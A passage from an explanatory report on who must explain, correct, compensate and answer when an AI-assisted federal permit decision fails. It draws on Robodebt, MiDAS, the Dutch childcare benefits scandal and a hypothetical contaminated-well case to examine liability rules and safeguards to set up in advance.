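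| Conclusion | "Pumping during construction could lower this well. The evidence does not show that the effect would be minor." |
| Checks | Hydrologist opened the source for every statement; 14 hours |
| Who signed | J. Moreno, hydrologist, 23 September; second reader for the conclusion, L. Chen, 25 September |

Software can fill in the tool, sources, prompt and output. The hydrologist has to write only what she changed and why, which might take her a quarter of an hour. The entry covers five of the eleven questions in Governing for Impact's comment: how the agency used AI, what the prompts were, what the outputs were, what staff did with the outputs and how they checked them. The other six, such as how the agency bought the tool and what the supplier trained it on, have the same answers for every section, so the agency can put those answers in one file for the tool and link each entry to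 it.

The full entry belongs in the administrative record, and a version without confidential locations can go in an appendix to the public study. If the hydrologist changed nothing, she should name the two or three statements she found most doubtful and explain why she accepted them. She should write this on the day she accepts the section, since a court may disregard reasons she gives only after someone has sued.

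## Deciding who answers when an AI-supported decision fails

The record entry for the groundwater section shows which hydrologist accepted it and what she checked. If the rancher's well later goes bad, hers will be the first name anyone finds, whether or not she could have prevented the mistake. An agency should therefore decide in advance who must do what when a decision fails.

Somebody has to explain how the agency reached the decision, correct it, compensate the people it harmed, and accept discipline or legal liability for any misconduct. These four duties often fall on different people. A government can pay victims without disciplining anyone, for example, or dismiss an official and leave the victims with nothing. For a permit, a sensible division would be:

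| Who | Explain | Correct | Compensate | Discipline or liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who signed | What she concluded, on what evidence, and what she checked | Reassess the section with the missing evidence | Normally nothing from her own pocket | For dishonesty, or for carelessness she had the time and information to avoid |
| Manager who set the time allowed | Why the review got that many hours and that reviewer | Pause new drafts and find staff for the recheck | Normally nothing personally | For limits that made a real review impossible, or for ignoring warnings |
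| Agency head | What the agency knew, and when | Stop the tool and reopen affected permits | Find the money, or ask the legislature for it | For burying legal advice or misleading watchdogs |
| Vendor | The model version, the settings and any known faults | Repair the tool and keep the old version for investigators | Whatever the contract or a court requires | Loss of the contract, or a lawsuit |
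| Applicant | What its studies covered and left out | Stop the harmful activity and clean up | Often the first to pay, because its project did the damage | Penalties for breaking permit conditions or giving false information |

Three well-documented failures show how governments have handled these duties. All three involved welfare benefits and used fixed rules or risk scores, not language models. A lawyer points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". A language model's mistakes are less uniform than those of a fixed rule. But much of the harm came from people who removed checks or ignored warnings, and a permit office could do the same with any tool.

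### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare department with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt, even though the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would average her pay to A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

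The department had matched this data for years, but only to pick out files for a person to check. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and contacted the employer if the claimant couldn't explain the difference. According to the overview from the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), from late 2016 the system instead sent out 20,000 notices a week, and claimants had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

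The policy department's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In January 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, that the government was raising debts that did not exist. Taylor resigned that July. When tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. Outside solicitors reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion in August 2018, but the government never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court.

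The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, although the budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Some victims took their own lives.

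Discipline took even longer and affected fewer people. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. Neither could be sanctioned because both had left. Four serving employees received penalties ranging from reprimands to demotions, according to the Commission's *Executive summary* of the inquiry.

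In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, both named in Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. Nobody will be prosecuted over the findings. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

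Most of the published findings concern what officials did after they had reason to doubt the scheme. As the public service commissioner wrote, "No one has breached the Code because they had an idea". Setting deadlines without considering staff capacity or the quality of their work was one kind of breach, and it is especially relevant to a permit office. A manager who gives a hydrologist 34 minutes to do a 14-hour check is setting that kind of deadline.

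### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency also spread people's earnings evenly over time and accused them of fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), opened to claimants in October 2013. It used logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules. Claimants were guilty of fraud under those rules if they did not return a questionnaire or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*.

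The old system had required staff to use judgement. For the new one, the state asked suppliers for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The opinion also describes the warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic and that nobody acted on his advice. It is unclear which director he told. Staff later warned the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015. When the US Department of Labor told her that September that software may not make such findings, she replied that the rules contained no such limit. Geskey then drafted a formal response making the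 same argument, although the agency had already stopped the practice.

The state paid $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency had first estimated that the automatic fraud findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The settlement covered so few of them partly because of a filing deadline. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that a 2019 ruling limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Some others received refunds outside the lawsuit.

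No official had to pay damages in the main federal case. A court dismissed the claims against several officials because they had not shaped the policies. In June 2023, Moffett-Massey and Geskey won qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took their money, and no earlier case had held such a procedure inadequate. Claims against two of the companies that helped build MiDAS were still pending then.

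### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and reclaimed it if it suspected fraud or found mistakes. It often demanded a whole year's allowance back because a parent had failed to pay or document a small contribution, which left families owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores, so there was a person in the loop. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The officials did not know why a score was high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

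The model was only part of the problem. Many families came under suspicion through staff investigations of childminding agencies, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the parents' lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing the issue.

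A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. It first estimated that there were about 26,000 such parents, but later counts are much higher. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, so one part of the state paid another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for repairing the damage in December 2024.

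### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over a plane they rarely flew by hand at that altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had shaped both the situation and their skills.

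The opposite worry is that everyone will escape responsibility by blaming the AI. A supplier can point out that the agency approved the output, and the agency can reply that its staff relied on an expert product. The federal judge in the humanities grants case rejected the government's attempt to separate itself from ChatGPT, but few failures reach a judge.

The benefits scandals offer more support for the second worry. Front-line staff mostly escaped blame, and the Royal Commission praised Taylor, partly because the designers had removed staff from the decisions. In a permit review, a specialist still takes part in the decision and signs her name, so she is more exposed to blame. Green's warning that agencies will blame the reviewer applies to her.

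A fair agency would assign blame according to each person's control over the decision, asking what they knew, what they could change and how much time they had. The groundwater record should name the manager who set the hours as well as the hydrologist who worked them, and note any request she made for more time. She should still answer for any checks she skipped despite having time to do them. The head of the agency remains responsible after delegating, because leaders who delegate "retain accountability for their work", as the Australian commissioner put it.

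### Why compensation is hard to get

A court that finds fault with a federal permit can send it back to the agency, but the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't let the court award damages. A person who wants damages from the United States usually has to use the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows some claims for employees' negligence. The government otherwise has sovereign immunity, meaning nobody can sue it without its consent.

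The act contains a large exception for discretionary functions. Courts apply a two-part test:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy required a specific action and she didn't take it, the exception doesn't protect the government.
2. If she did have a choice, was it the kind that involves weighing public policy, such as safety against cost? If so, the government is immune, even if she chose badly.

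In the leading case, *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because the agency had no discretion to skip that step.

Under this test, vague rules on AI use protect an agency from liability better than precise ones. If an agency's policy calls only for "human oversight", a court will probably treat the amount of checking as a matter of discretion. If the policy requires a hydrologist to run a second search before she signs, and she doesn't, the rancher has a much better claim. The agency should still choose the precise rule because it is more likely to prevent the damage, though its lawyers may prefer the vague one. Even with a precise rule, the rancher would have to show that a private person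 would be liable under state law for similar carelessness, and the act separately bars claims based on misrepresentation.

She can't normally sue the hydrologist instead. Under a 1988 law, the United States takes the employee's place as defendant if the employee was doing her job, and the exceptions still apply.

Vendors have their own protections. Under the usual federal terms for commercial products, a supplier isn't liable to the government for consequential damages from defects in goods the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The cost of a ruined aquifer would probably count as consequential damages. Software licences often also cap liability at the price paid and include instructions to check every output. The rancher never signed the contract, but if she sues, the vendor may argue that it followed the government's specifications. The Supreme Court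 accepted such a defence in a 1988 case about a military helicopter, but whether it applies beyond military equipment is disputed.

The Michigan case shows that these defences can fail. FAST, which built MiDAS, argued that the system was not a "person" who could violate rights, but an appeals court had already replied that "MiDAS did not create itself". FAST and CSG, a consultant, also argued that the state alone had caused the harm. The district court held in 2021 that a jury could find otherwise. CSG had recommended spreading people's earnings, and it was a "natural consequence" that the state followed its expert's advice. FAST had promised in its contract that letters to claimants would meet legal requirements.

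Private companies also can't claim the qualified immunity that later protected the two supervisors, so the vendors were more exposed to liability than the officials who hired them. But the claims rested on a civil rights law that covers people acting for a state, so it would not normally help someone harmed by a federal permit.

### Engineers who seal AI drafts

Licensed engineers have a personal duty that most agency specialists don't. When an engineer puts her seal on a drainage plan for the solar farm, she certifies that she prepared it or had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning she directed it and made the engineering decisions. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids engineers to sign plans outside their competence or plans not prepared under their direction and control. State licensing boards enforce similar rules and can suspend a licence.

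NSPE's ethics board applied the code to AI in Case 24-02. An environmental engineer had used AI to draft both a report about a contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater equipment at the same site. The engineer reviewed the report thoroughly but only briefly checked the plans before sealing them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans, though it did not object to the use of AI as such.

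An engineer can meet this standard with an AI draft if she sets the design requirements, repeats the critical calculations and can defend each choice without referring to the tool. If she can't find out how the tool sized a drainage pond, she should size it herself. Sealing the design makes her responsible for it, and no software licence can transfer that responsibility to the vendor.

Many states exempt federal employees from licensing, so the licensing rules may apply to the developer's engineer but not to the BLM hydrologist who reviews the plans. Being subject to those rules gives the engineer a strong reason to be careful, but the agency has no reason to review the plans less carefully, because a seal certifies the engineer's work and not the decision to approve the project.

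### A contaminated well

Suppose the developer of the solar farm drills a well to supply water for construction. An old airstrip nearby once leaked fuel into the ground. A 2011 study in the agency's files mapped the fuel and warned that heavy pumping could draw it towards the ranch. The AI tool leaves this study out of its draft, the hydrologist doesn't notice, and the official signs the permit in March. Pumping starts in June, and in August the rancher's water smells of fuel. A test finds 12 micrograms of benzene per litre, above the federal limit of 5 for public drinking water.

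The first job is to protect people, even before the cause is known. The developer stops pumping and delivers clean water to the ranch. If it refuses, BLM can order an immediate temporary suspension to protect health or the environment. The county tests the neighbours' wells. The hydrologist reads the 2011 study and writes new conditions, which might include moving the construction well and placing monitoring wells between the airstrip and the ranch.

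Investigators then repeat the search, using the saved prompt, settings and model version. The study comes 31st in the results because it is named after the airstrip and hardly mentions wells. The tool passes only the first 20 results to the model. The draft contained no gap marker because the tool had found plenty of other material on groundwater. The hydrologist had opened every source the draft cited, and all of them supported the text. She would normally have run a second search of her own, but her manager had allowed only 4 hours for a check that takes 14.

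The well would probably have been safe if any one of several things had been different, such as the search limit, the time allowed or the position of the construction well. Being one of several contributors doesn't by itself clear a defendant, as the Michigan court noted. But the rancher would also have to show that the study would have changed the permit, and NEPA would have allowed the agency to read the warning and approve the same construction well anyway.

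She probably has the best chance of getting compensation from the developer. BLM's rules make the holder of a right-of-way liable for damage from its use of the land, and require it to cover claims against the United States. The company that leaked the fuel may also have to pay, if it still exists. The developer could try to recover some of the money from its consultant, who had studied only the area within one mile. A claim against the agency would be much weaker, unless a written rule had required the second search.

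As for discipline, the hydrologist has to explain her review and correct it, but on these facts she shouldn't be punished. The manager has more to answer for, because the office's own records showed how long a proper check took. Different facts would shift the responsibility:

| If investigators found that... | More responsibility would fall on |
|---|---|
| The draft listed the 2011 study as unreadable, and the hydrologist had time to open it but didn't | The hydrologist |
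| Tests had shown that the 20-result limit missed important studies, and the manager kept it to save money | The manager |
| Two other offices had reported the same fault, and headquarters did nothing | The agency head |
| The vendor had set the limit and told nobody | The vendor |
| The developer had a copy of the study and left it out of its application | The developer |

### What to settle before the first permit

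The agency could have prepared for most of this before it used the tool:

- **A named owner.** One official answers for the tool across all projects, including its settings and test results. She needs a budget and a deputy, and her name should appear in every record entry. Otherwise the 20-result limit belongs to nobody.
- **The power to stop.** The owner can switch the tool off the same day, without waiting for the vendor or for the managers whose deadlines will suffer. MiDAS went on issuing automatic fraud findings for about 22 months.
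- **Incident reports.** Staff report wrong outputs and near misses on a short form, with a copy to someone outside the project's chain of command. The owner has to reply in writing by a fixed date. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar discipline for draft legal advice, which departments should finalise within three months or record why they have not.
- **A search for other affected permits.** Suppose the agency used the same setting in 200 reviews, the tool drops an important study in 3% of them, and specialists notice half of those omissions. About three approved permits then have the same flaw, and nobody knows which. Staff should repeat all 200 searches without the limit and read whatever is new, starting with projects where construction hasn't begun.
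- **An appeal to a human.** An appeal to the Interior Department's board normally has to arrive within 30 days of the decision, and the rancher's water went bad after five months. She needs a telephone number that stays open for the life of the project, and a specialist who did not work on the original review and has authority to reopen it.
- **Contract terms.** The vendor discloses every setting that limits what the tool reads, reports known faults within days and helps with investigations. An express warranty should cover these promises, because the usual exclusion of consequential damages gives way to one. The liability cap should reflect the harm a bad permit could do, and the vendor should carry insurance to match. Vendors will charge more for this, and a small one may refuse.

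The Royal Commission also recommended plain-language notice of automated decisions, a clear path to review for the people affected, and published rules that independent experts can examine. The Australian government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of failure. The article is about welfare, but its objection also applies to permits. An appeal might get the rancher clean water, but if the manager still allows 4 hours for a 14-hour check, the next hydrologist won't have time for a second search either.
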